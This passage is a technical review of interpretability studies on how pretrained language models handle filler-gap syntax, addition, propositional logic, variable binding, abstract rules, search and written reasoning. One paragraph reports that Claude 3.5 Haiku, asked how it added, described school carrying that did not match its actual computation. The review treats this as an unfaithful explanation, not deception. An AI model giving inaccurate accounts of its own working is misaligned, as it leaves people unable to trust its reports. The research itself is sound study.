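"I know what the lion ate" is a complete sentence, but "I know that the lion ate" seems to need an object. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after "ate" a gap. The same relation occurs in different constructions, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters use a shared mechanism for seven of these constructions.

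Their method, distributed alignment search, patches one direction in the residual stream instead of a whole component. Let *b* be the vector from the sentence with "that", and *s* the vector at the same place in the sentence with "what". The method learns a direction *a* of length 1 and replaces *b* with

*b*′ = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*.

The new vector matches *s* along *a* and is otherwise unchanged. Training adjusts *a* until the swap makes the model end the sentence as if it contained "what". Success on the training construction is weak evidence of a mechanism, since the search may find any direction that forces the desired output. Transfer to other constructions is stronger evidence. Boguraev and colleagues found that directions trained on some constructions also worked on held-out ones, and much better than on control tasks such as subject-verb agreement.

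The transfer had limits that a general rule of grammar would not predict. It was weaker between "who" and "what", even though the choice between them shouldn't affect the structure of the sentence. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to the middle of two-clause sentences, but had a clear effect again by the final verb.

Some sentences block the relation between filler and gap. Most people accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but find "I know what he hates art and loves" odd. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared human ratings of 33 such cases with how strongly 25 models linked the filler to the gap, and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.80. In three of the smaller models, directions learned from simple questions had more effect on sentences where the model more strongly expected a gap. The models therefore seem to use their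 ordinary mechanism for these sentences and suppress it to different degrees. A strict definition of an algorithm is hard to apply here because people's judgements also vary by degrees, so there isn't always a single right answer to compute.

### How shallow the circuits are

The indirect-object circuit resembles a short program. Its steps have a fixed order, and later steps depend on a location that researchers can change. It also reuses induction heads, which otherwise help to continue repeated text. The number signal in Pythia-1B is a similar intermediate variable, used in several types of sentence.

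However, none of these circuits contains anything like a loop, whereas the small tree-searching model repeated one operation layer after layer. Finding the indirect object takes a single pass through a few different operations. A longer sentence doesn't necessarily require more operations, because an attention head can reach a distant word as directly as a nearby one. Deeply nested clauses would be more demanding, since a model has to track several subjects and match each to its verb, but the templates in these studies have only one or two clauses. The model also never has to select between procedures, since even the backup name movers only take over a job that other heads normally do.

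The sentences don't require loops or choices, so the absence of loops and choices from the circuits is weak evidence about what the models can do on other tasks. The tasks are shallow, but the explanations also have a separate problem, which is that even on these simple sentences, the object in John's hand or the noun next to the verb can change the model's answer.

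## How pretrained models do arithmetic

An addition task requires a model to produce one particular number out of hundreds, while the indirect-object task requires it to choose between two names. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how pretrained models do addition, which seem incompatible at first.

Many of the models have a single token for every number up to several hundred. The prompt "36 + 59 =" is then four tokens long, and the model has to produce 95 as one token in a single pass. The studies broadly agree that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the equals sign, and that MLPs in the middle and later layers turn them into the answer. They disagree about how the MLPs do this.

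### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems, such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations. The researchers kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, they used activation patching to find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for high faithfulness.

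The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. The main types of rule are easy to illustrate with 36 + 59:

| Type of rule | An example that 36 + 59 satisfies |
|---|---|
| Range of one number | the first number is in the thirties |
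| Remainder of one number | the first number is even |
| Range of the result | the result is in the nineties |
| Remainder of the result | the result is a multiple of 5 |
| Digit pattern of the result | the result ends in 5 |

Neurons that respond to the result often raise the logits of the numbers that fit their rule. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers mostly supply information to later layers. 95 gets a small boost from every rule it satisfies, so no single rule needs to pick it out. This mechanism is called a "bag of heuristics".

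The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers wrote the rules after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this builds human expectations into the result.

Two experiments tested whether the rules matter. In the first, disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems covered by the corresponding rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In the second, disabling neurons for rules that a given problem satisfied reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules it didn't satisfy. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

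These experiments support the labels, but they are weaker evidence that the rules form an unorganised bag. Disabling a component for "ends in 5" would reduce accuracy mainly on problems whose answers end in 5, even if that component were part of an organised algorithm.

On 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the matching neurons together boosted the correct answer slightly less than on 50 it got right. The errors don't come from missing rules, because the model had more matching neurons, on average, for the problems it got wrong.

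The rules also formed gradually. Pythia-6.9B first did arithmetic well at 23,000 training steps. At each checkpoint examined from then to the final step, 143,000, neurons that kept the same rule until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. There was no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, whereas the small models that grokked modular addition first memorised their answers.

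### Numbers on a helix

Other studies start with how models represent numbers. Zhou et al. (2024) found that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition depended on Fourier features, and reported preliminary signs of similar features in larger models without such fine-tuning. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

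Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the vector for a number *a* is approximately

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)],

where the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The brackets contain nine values, and the fitted matrix *C* places them in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would wind around a circle while rising along a straight line, which makes a helix. Here, four circles share one line.

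They argue that the models add by a form of the clock procedure that small transformers learn for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles add up as follows, ignoring full turns:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
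| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

As in the small models, using several circles helps separate the right answer from its neighbours. 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, but the straight line separates them. No separate step carries a 1, because the 342-degree angle already includes the carry.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and patched in a representation of the first number from another sum. The number's actual vector raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. The fitted helix, which has only nine values, raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't the model's entire representation of a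 number.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also traces the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 mostly convert it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted periodic formulas preserved roughly three-quarters of the performance the model had with the real inputs.

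Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLPs 14 to 18 use the same trigonometric identities as the clock, but they could not isolate that calculation, which is the central step of the account. Many procedures could turn the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95, including a collection of neurons that each follow a rule. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

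### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and describe two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the second path combines the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5. If the first path narrows the sum to a range such as 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Neither path needs to carry a 1, as long as the estimate is accurate to within about five.

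When asked how it got its answer, the model described the carrying method taught in schools, which doesn't match the two paths. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of carrying, but learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in ordinary training requires the model's explanation to match its method, and the mismatch doesn't imply any intention to mislead.

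The explanation also came after the answer, so the model could not have used it to find the answer. This reasoning does not apply to carrying that a model writes out before it answers. Attribution graphs leave part of the computation in error terms, so a carry inside the model could have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model does no carrying at all.

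### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* for a more orderly mechanism, in which separate groups of MLP neurons produce the ones, tens and hundreds digits in parallel. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all encode three-digit numbers as single tokens, so any digit circuits in these models can't simply result from reading numbers one digit at a time.

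The researchers first gave each model 1,000 additions without carries. They scored every neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably helps with the ones digit, because all three sums have 7 + 1 in that column.

They then swapped one group of neurons at a time. The model might be working on 347 + 231, which is 578, while the neurons for the ones digit received their values from 261 + 512, which is 773. If those neurons control only the ones digit, the answer should be 573. The share of 200 additions in which the model switched to the predicted answer was:

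| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps mostly affected the intended digit. In Llama 3 8B, for example, swapping the hundreds neurons raised the probability of the predicted answer by 46 percentage points, and that of any other mixture of the two answers by about 5 points at most. Swapping the ones neurons sometimes changed the tens digit too. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most swaps failed to produce the predicted answer.

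The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, the digit circuits for addition together contained an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer, whereas *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found 1.5% sufficient. The two figures measure different things, because a neuron can respond to the digits in a column without contributing much to the answer. The digit circuits therefore probably include many neurons that the model could do without.

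For 36 + 59, separate digit circuits would produce 5 in the ones column and 8 in the tens column, and something would still have to turn the 8 into a 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the neurons for the ones digit also supply the carry. While the model was again working on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced those neurons' values with values from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The swap favoured 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, much more than 582. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, but they did not find it.

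They suggest that many of the heuristics could be parts of digit circuits. In a small follow-up, they found a neuron in the ones circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. This is consistent with both accounts describing the same neurons, although the researchers consider the comparison preliminary. The addition and subtraction circuits shared only 9% to 20% of their 100 highest-scoring neurons, depending on the digit. Small models trained on both operations reused far more of their circuitry.

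### Looking one digit ahead

Models with only single-digit tokens write 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, so they need the carry before they write the 9. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models check only the next column. Let *t* be the sum of the digits in that column, and let *c* be the largest carry that could enter it when adding *k* numbers, which is 9*k*/10 rounded down. The carry is then one of

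⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values differ, the model has to guess. For 36 + 59, *t* is 15 and *c* is 1, so both values are 1 and the first digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9 and the two values are 0 and 1. The model might start its answer with either 3 or 4, although the correct sum is 402.

With two numbers, the rule is uncertain only when *t* is 9. Baeumel and colleagues treat this as one of 19 equally likely sums and predict that models will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B scored 98.0% and Mistral-7B 97.5%, both close to the prediction. But with random digits, one pair in ten adds up to 9, not one in 19, which lowers the predicted accuracy to 95%. Both models did better than that, so they may not be guessing entirely at random when *t* is 9.

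The pattern of errors is better evidence. The researchers tested Gemma and Mistral on five sets of 100 problems with different kinds of carries. The models were less accurate on the first digit only in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, one with a carry from the ones column and one without. Consistent with this, probes recovered the ones digit of the answer less than 24% of the time while the models were computing the first digit.

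Adding more numbers makes the rule less reliable because larger carries are possible. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain, and Baeumel and colleagues predict an accuracy of 87.8% on the first digit. As the count rose from two numbers to eleven, the accuracy of Gemma and Mistral fell roughly as predicted, but it was somewhat lower than predicted for the sums with the most numbers.

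When Llama 3 8B adds, it apparently looks ahead by only one digit, even though each of its tokens contains three. In the six-digit sum 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token of the answer, 223, depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. On sums like this, the model often got the last digit of the first token wrong. It did much better when the carry started in the hundreds column.

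The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez trained only on addition checked two columns ahead, further than these general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models or compare the models' performance with and without written working. Their account concerns how a model links the parts of a long answer, so it does not explain how a model with a single token for 95 adds 36 and 59.

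### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on a problem's format. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 75% of multiplication problems written in symbols, 97% of those written in Python and 65% of those written as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) investigated whether the model uses different neurons for the three formats. They also studied two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

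The researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer in each format, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. In one test, they kept these shared neurons working and replaced the other neurons in the later MLPs with average values. With about 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, the model nearly matched its full performance on addition and subtraction. Disabling the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Attention heads and earlier layers worked normally throughout, so these tests are evidence of shared neurons only in the later part of the calculation.

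Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions written as symbols, and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures mostly come from how the circuit is activated. But in the successful run, the model had already computed the right answer by these late layers, so the copied activations may only have carried that answer. The result is good evidence that later components use these neurons in the same way in every format, but it doesn't explain why the neurons activated differently in the failed run.

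The rules that describe the neurons varied more across formats than the neurons' usefulness did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though 53.9% did for addition. This standard is strict because one neuron can match several types, and each neuron's lists of types did overlap substantially across formats. Even so, a neuron's role in a calculation may be more stable than a label such as "result in this range" suggests.

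### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between the heuristics and the circles. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could solve the problem by moving six places around it.

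The researchers used distributed alignment search, the method that Boguraev and colleagues applied to fillers and gaps, to find where the model combines the month with the number. An MLP in layer 18 receives both at the last position. They could change either one with more than 95% success just before this MLP, but much less reliably after it. The same was true for weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition followed a similar pattern. A circular representation of the answer month appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

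If the intermediate result is an ordinary number, it should still work when copied into another task. Feucht and colleagues copied it from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February, which corresponds to 14. When they copied it from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The intermediate result also differed for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

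The answers that were 100 too high fit the circular account. The periods found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Questions about months involve only small sums, and the model may not represent the hundreds digit when it answers them.

This also explains some of the model's errors on months questions, where it often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month. For example, it gave a wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, for which the correct total is 30. Among the months questions it got wrong, copying the intermediate result into an ordinary sum produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

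Within the MLP in layer 18, accuracy on ordinary addition depended mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds at regular intervals as the sum increases, and its output acts as an arrow on the circle with the same period. The arrows from the neurons with period 5, for example, combine to point at the remainder when the sum is divided by 5.

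Each of these neurons follows a rule about remainders, like those in the bag of heuristics, and together they calculate a position on a circle. For instance, two of them distinguish even from odd sums, and disabling both shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

The analysis also identifies part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two signals. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each input, so they perform the kind of multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. For ordinary addition, however, both signals already depended on both numbers. The detailed evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February.

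### Where the accounts disagree

For sums with single-token answers, most of the accounts probably describe parts of the same mechanism. A rule for multiples of 5, a position on the circle with period 5 and part of a circuit for the ones digit could all describe the same neurons. The rough size that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes could correspond to a long period or to the straight line in the helix. If so, "bag of heuristics" understates how well the neurons work together, and "clock" suggests a cleaner calculation than anyone has yet found in these models.

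The accounts disagree about whether the model needs a carry. Circles can produce 95 without one, and so can combining rough size with the last digit, but separate digit circuits can't. The swap from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 helps test these accounts. If the model had combined the old size, 578, with the new last digit, 2, the swap should have favoured 582, the nearest number ending in 2, but it favoured 572. Across pairs of sums built like this one, the nearest number would include the extra ten about half the time, so answers with the extra ten should have been about as common as answers without it. They were much rarer. This supports a separate tens digit, at least for three-digit sums, but it isn't decisive, because the swap replaced so many neurons that it may also have disturbed the estimate of size.

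A better experiment would search for the carry itself. Researchers could use distributed alignment search to find the directions that best predict it. As in the earlier test for a carry variable, they could then copy the values from 17 + 15 = 32 into a sum that doesn't carry, such as 31 + 54 = 85. The accounts predict different answers:

| What the copied values represent | Expected answer |
|---|---|
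| A separate carry | 95 |
| A rough size or a position on the circle with period 100 | about 35 |
| One of many overlapping rules | usually still 85 |

If the answers were consistent with a separate carry step, even for pairs of sums left out of the search, the model would be computing the carry, which Claude 3.5 Haiku described but apparently did not use.

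## Logic, search and variable binding in pretrained models

Lee and colleagues criticised small-scale studies and shallow tasks in 2025. By then, a few researchers had looked inside pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters as the models solved simple logic problems and applied abstract rules. Others have since studied search and long written solutions. These tasks are harder to analyse than an addition such as 36 + 59, because the model has to identify the relevant parts of the prompt before it can calculate anything.

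### Finding the right rule

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave three pretrained models problems like this one:

Rules: if A or B, then C. If D, then E.

Facts: A is true. B is false. D is also true.

Question: is C true or false?

The prompt also contained a few worked examples, so the models answered with a short proof, which here should begin "A is true". To get the first letter right, a model has to pick the rule that ends in C, ignore the one about D and E, and find the fact that settles "A or B". Hong and colleagues concentrated on the first letter because it was wrong in every faulty proof on "or" problems. Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof for about 70% of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

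To find the circuit, the researchers changed C to E in the question, which changes the right first letter from A to D, and patched one component at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of attention heads had most of the effect:

| Group | Layer of a typical head | What the heads do in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | at the C in the question, attend to the C at the end of the matching rule |
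| Rule-moving | 23 | bring this information to the end of the prompt |
| Fact-processing | 26 | attend to the sentence "A is true" |
| Decision | 30 | attend to the letter A, which the model then writes |

Hong and colleagues then let 13 of these heads work normally and froze all other heads at their values from the altered prompt. The model kept 94% of its preference for the right letter. When the fact-processing heads were also frozen, it kept 17%, and when any one of the other groups was frozen instead, it favoured the answer to the altered question. More specific changes to the prompt affected the expected heads. For example, swapping the truth values in the facts acted mainly through the fact-processing heads.

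Like the circuit for indirect objects, this one resembles a short program. But in the example above, a model could find the right letter by picking whichever fact in the rule is true, without using the word "or". The study of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B used only "or" problems, so it doesn't rule this out. Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B on problems that required it to distinguish "or" from "and", and found further heads that attend to these words and strongly influence the answer. Their analysis of this model was less complete, and the model's steps were less strictly sequential, since some fact-processing heads affected the output directly.

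They also trained three-layer transformers from scratch on the task. These were almost perfect, and more accurate than the pretrained models, but their procedure was less orderly. They mixed the steps together and computed part of the answer early, whereas the pretrained models did little until they had read the question.

### Working out a truth value

Choosing the letter A is mostly a matter of retrieval, which may be why the MLPs hardly mattered in Gemma-2-9B, although they do most of the work in arithmetic. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems in which the model has to calculate a truth value:

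A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The sign ¬ means "not", so the answer is True. The models had to give it immediately, without written steps. The 20,000 problems cover 11 rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". About half have two hops, meaning that the model is supposed to work out an intermediate value, such as C, and then use it in a second expression, such as "C or D". Some of these can be solved without the intermediate value. In one published example, D is true, so "C or D" is true whatever C is.

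Each problem has a counterpart with the opposite answer, usually made by changing the facts. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, and proposed four mechanisms.

They call the first one staged computation. The facts matter mostly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. They tested this one layer at a time, by replacing the attention and MLP outputs for one part of the prompt with an average over the whole prompt and measuring how much the model's support for the right answer fell. The three stages overlapped, but their order was the same in all four models. The order also held when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the text. The late effect of the question is less informative, because the model gives its answer there.

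Information transmission means that information collects at the last token of each part. Chen and colleagues patched single positions from one twin into the other. The largest effect came from restoring the word "False" in "B is False" in early layers, the end of the expression in middle layers, and the end of the question in late layers. The other positions had almost no effect.

In the third mechanism, fact retrospection, the model returns to the facts after first processing them. In the middle layers, the effect of patching moves from the truth value to mentions of the variable, as if attention heads were copying "False" to the places where the model needs B. This shift was clear in the Qwen models, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, so the evidence doesn't support Chen and colleagues' description of it as universal. The truth values also kept some influence in late layers, which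 tended to be greater on harder problems (average correlation 0.45).

Finally, Chen and colleagues sorted influential attention heads by what they attend to. Splitting heads attend to commas, transmission heads gather information within one part of the prompt, and fact-retrieval heads look back at the words "True" and "False". The researchers then disabled 64 heads of each type in Qwen3-14B and measured the change in the right answer's lead over the wrong one, which can't exceed 1:

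| Heads disabled | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.39 |
| Random heads outside these groups | +0.04 |

In Llama, disabling eight heads of any type did about as much damage as disabling more, so the types were hard to tell apart. Even disabling random heads made Mistral worse. The causal evidence for specialised heads therefore comes mainly from the Qwen models.

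All of these tests used only problems where the model answered both twins correctly. When the facts came first, the Qwen models did so on about three-quarters of the problems, but Llama and Mistral did so on only 35% to 38%. Random guessing would get both twins right a quarter of the time, so lucky guesses may have added noise to the Llama and Mistral results.

The study also doesn't explain how the model applies "or" or "not". Chen and colleagues know at which layers the MLPs matter, but not whether the MLPs store truth values, apply the connectives or combine the results. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition similarly left a middle step unexplained. The accuracy figures suggest that the missing step in the logic study is not an exact algorithm. Qwen3-14B solved every problem based on De Morgan's laws, such as the one above, but only 54% of those based on the rule that A and ¬A can't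 both be true. A procedure that looked up each value and applied each connective correctly would solve both kinds.

### Matching names with values

A model has to track which value belongs to A, not just that the prompt contains one "True" and one "False". Researchers call this binding, and ordinary text such as "Ann lives in Lima and Tom lives in Oslo" requires it just as much.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model gives each name and its city the same abstract label, called a binding ID. The vectors for Ann and Lima would both contain the first ID, and those for Tom and Oslo the second. When a question mentions Tom, the model would retrieve the city with the same ID. The IDs don't depend on the names or cities, so they work like variables in a program. If this is right, swapping the positions of the two city vectors shouldn't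 change the answer, because each vector keeps its ID. A model that relied on the order of the cities would instead pair Tom with Lima. Feng and Steinhardt also test the idea more directly with edits that change an ID but not the city.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes retrieval by a pair's position in the list as the prevailing view and examines how it fails when a prompt contains many pairs. It proposes two additional mechanisms. In the lexical one, the model finds the pair that contains the name in the question. This can't work for "Who lives in Oslo?", because Tom comes before Oslo in the text and a transformer attends only to earlier text, so the vector at "Tom" contains nothing about Oslo. The reflexive mechanism instead uses a pointer directly to the answer, Tom. Such a pointer fails if researchers patch it into a text where Tom doesn't appear, which helps distinguish this mechanism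 from the other two. If models combine these mechanisms, even looking up a stated fact may involve several procedures.

### Rules about any words at all

A program can also apply a rule to things it has never seen together. Consider this sequence:

cup tree cup, sun door sun, fish lamp

The next word should be "fish". An induction head can't supply it, because "lamp" hasn't appeared before and there is nothing to copy. The model has to notice that the third word in each group repeats the first. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B works out abstract rules, and describe three stages. On this sequence they would work as follows:

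| Layers | Type of head | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Symbol abstraction | the first two groups become A B A, and "fish lamp" becomes A B |
| Middle | Symbolic induction | after A B comes A |
| Late | Retrieval | in the last group, A stands for "fish" |

The heads in the middle layers do what induction heads do, but with variables instead of words. If the model used only these steps, it would have an algorithm for rules of this kind, because the steps don't depend on which words replace A and B. Yang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms like these, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and one family of tasks.

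*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) offers some support from small models. Transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also developed symbol abstraction heads, which inferred the rule from an example. The models then applied the rule to new words using what the study calls a rotation mechanism. The study reports that they reproduced some of the signatures found in pretrained models, so the early stage seems the best confirmed of the three.

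### Looking for breadth-first and depth-first search

The rule in the last example takes three stages however often it recurs. A search takes more steps as the graph grows, so it better tests whether a model can repeat an operation. In a case study, Eberle and colleagues described a small tree of connected rooms to Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether a path from the lobby to a goal was valid. The model had to answer yes or no in a single token.

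They compared the model with two textbook algorithms. Suppose the lobby leads to rooms A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F. Breadth-first search visits all the nearest rooms before going further, while depth-first search finishes one branch before starting the next:

| Step | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby → A | lobby → A |
| 2 | lobby → B | A → C |
| 3 | A → C | A → D |
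| 4 | A → D | lobby → B |
| 5 | B → E | B → E |
| 6 | B → F | B → F |

If each layer carried out one step, the model's internal vectors should show the connections in one of these orders. For every layer, Eberle and colleagues treated the two rooms with the most similar vectors as the connection the model was visiting. They then compared this sequence with every possible order of the two searches. On average, only 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first search and 24% a depth-first one, even though they allowed gaps between matching layers. The similarities between the room vectors also changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no sign of separate steps.

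The attention patterns were more orderly. Early and middle layers linked neighbouring rooms, attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and around layer 19 the last token's attention shifted to the right answer. The last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and more to the wrong path in only three. Results were similar in the 70-billion-parameter version, but it separated the right and wrong paths more clearly. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the models gradually direct their attention to the path that leads to the goal, rather than searching exhaustively.

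The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a model takes one step of the algorithm per layer. Saparov and colleagues' small transformers merged many paths at once in each layer, so they would probably have matched neither column, even though they did search. Eberle and colleagues' study is therefore evidence against models literally running the two sequential algorithms, but weaker evidence against parallel ones. The study also observed the models without intervening, so the attention to the correct path may be a by-product of the computation. The tree was only two steps deep, which left little to search.

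### Steps in a written solution

Several of the same researchers then studied models that write out their reasoning. *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared Microsoft's 40-layer Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further to write long solutions. It used four kinds of problem: the travelling salesperson problem, 3-SAT (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true), competition mathematics from the AIME, and finding paths in trees of 7 to 127 nodes.

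In the travelling salesperson problem, the model has to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A common heuristic is to go to the nearest unvisited city each time. For one of the study's six-city problems, this gives the route 0, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 and back to 0, with a length of 195. This is the shortest route, but the heuristic can miss the shortest route in other problems. Checking all 60 different round trips through six cities is guaranteed to find it.

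The researchers looked for steps like "go to the nearest city" inside the model. They saved the residual stream at layer 17 for every token of a few written solutions and sorted these vectors into 50 clusters of similar ones. They then read the text around the tokens in each cluster. One cluster, for instance, was active where the model picked the nearest city, and another just before it added up a route's length. For each cluster of interest, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens to get a vector *v*. To test whether *v* causes the step, they added it to the residual stream *h* while Phi-4 was writing a new solution:

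*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. The table shows how much the matching behaviour changed relative to normal, first at the best combination of layer and strength for each result and then at one fixed combination for all six vectors:

| Vector | Behaviour measured | Best setting | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | share of nearest-city routes | +56% | +1% |
| Generate path | number of different routes | +144% | +58% |
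| Compute distance | tokens before the first distance sum | −87% | −86% |
| Final answer | tokens before the final answer | −82% | −61% |
| Compare or verify | words of comparison | +1,104% | +31% |
| Compare or verify 2 | words of verification | +707% | −26% |

The first column of results looks impressive partly because it reports the largest effect among many combinations. Lippl and colleagues say that every vector except the nearest-neighbour one reliably produces its behaviour at the fixed setting. That is fair for three of the others, but one of the two verification vectors had a much smaller effect and the other reduced verification. Strong injections also suppressed other behaviour. At its best setting, the distance vector stopped the model from proposing any valid new routes.

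A vector might also work just by making certain words more likely, such as "better" or "check". To test this, the researchers built imitation vectors from the 100 tokens each original vector favoured most. The imitations were weaker than the originals in five of the six cases. In the sixth, words of comparison, the imitation was more than twice as strong, so the original's effect there may come mostly from making certain words more likely.

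The most specific result came from a simpler task, naming the first or last node of a path. Lippl and colleagues took vectors from this task and added them just after Phi-4 had written a route in a travelling salesperson solution. The first-node vector made Phi-4 mention the first city more often but not the last, and the last-node vector did the reverse. Vectors from the AIME solutions also transferred to the travelling salesperson problem, but they changed the share of nearest-city routes by only 3% to 6%.

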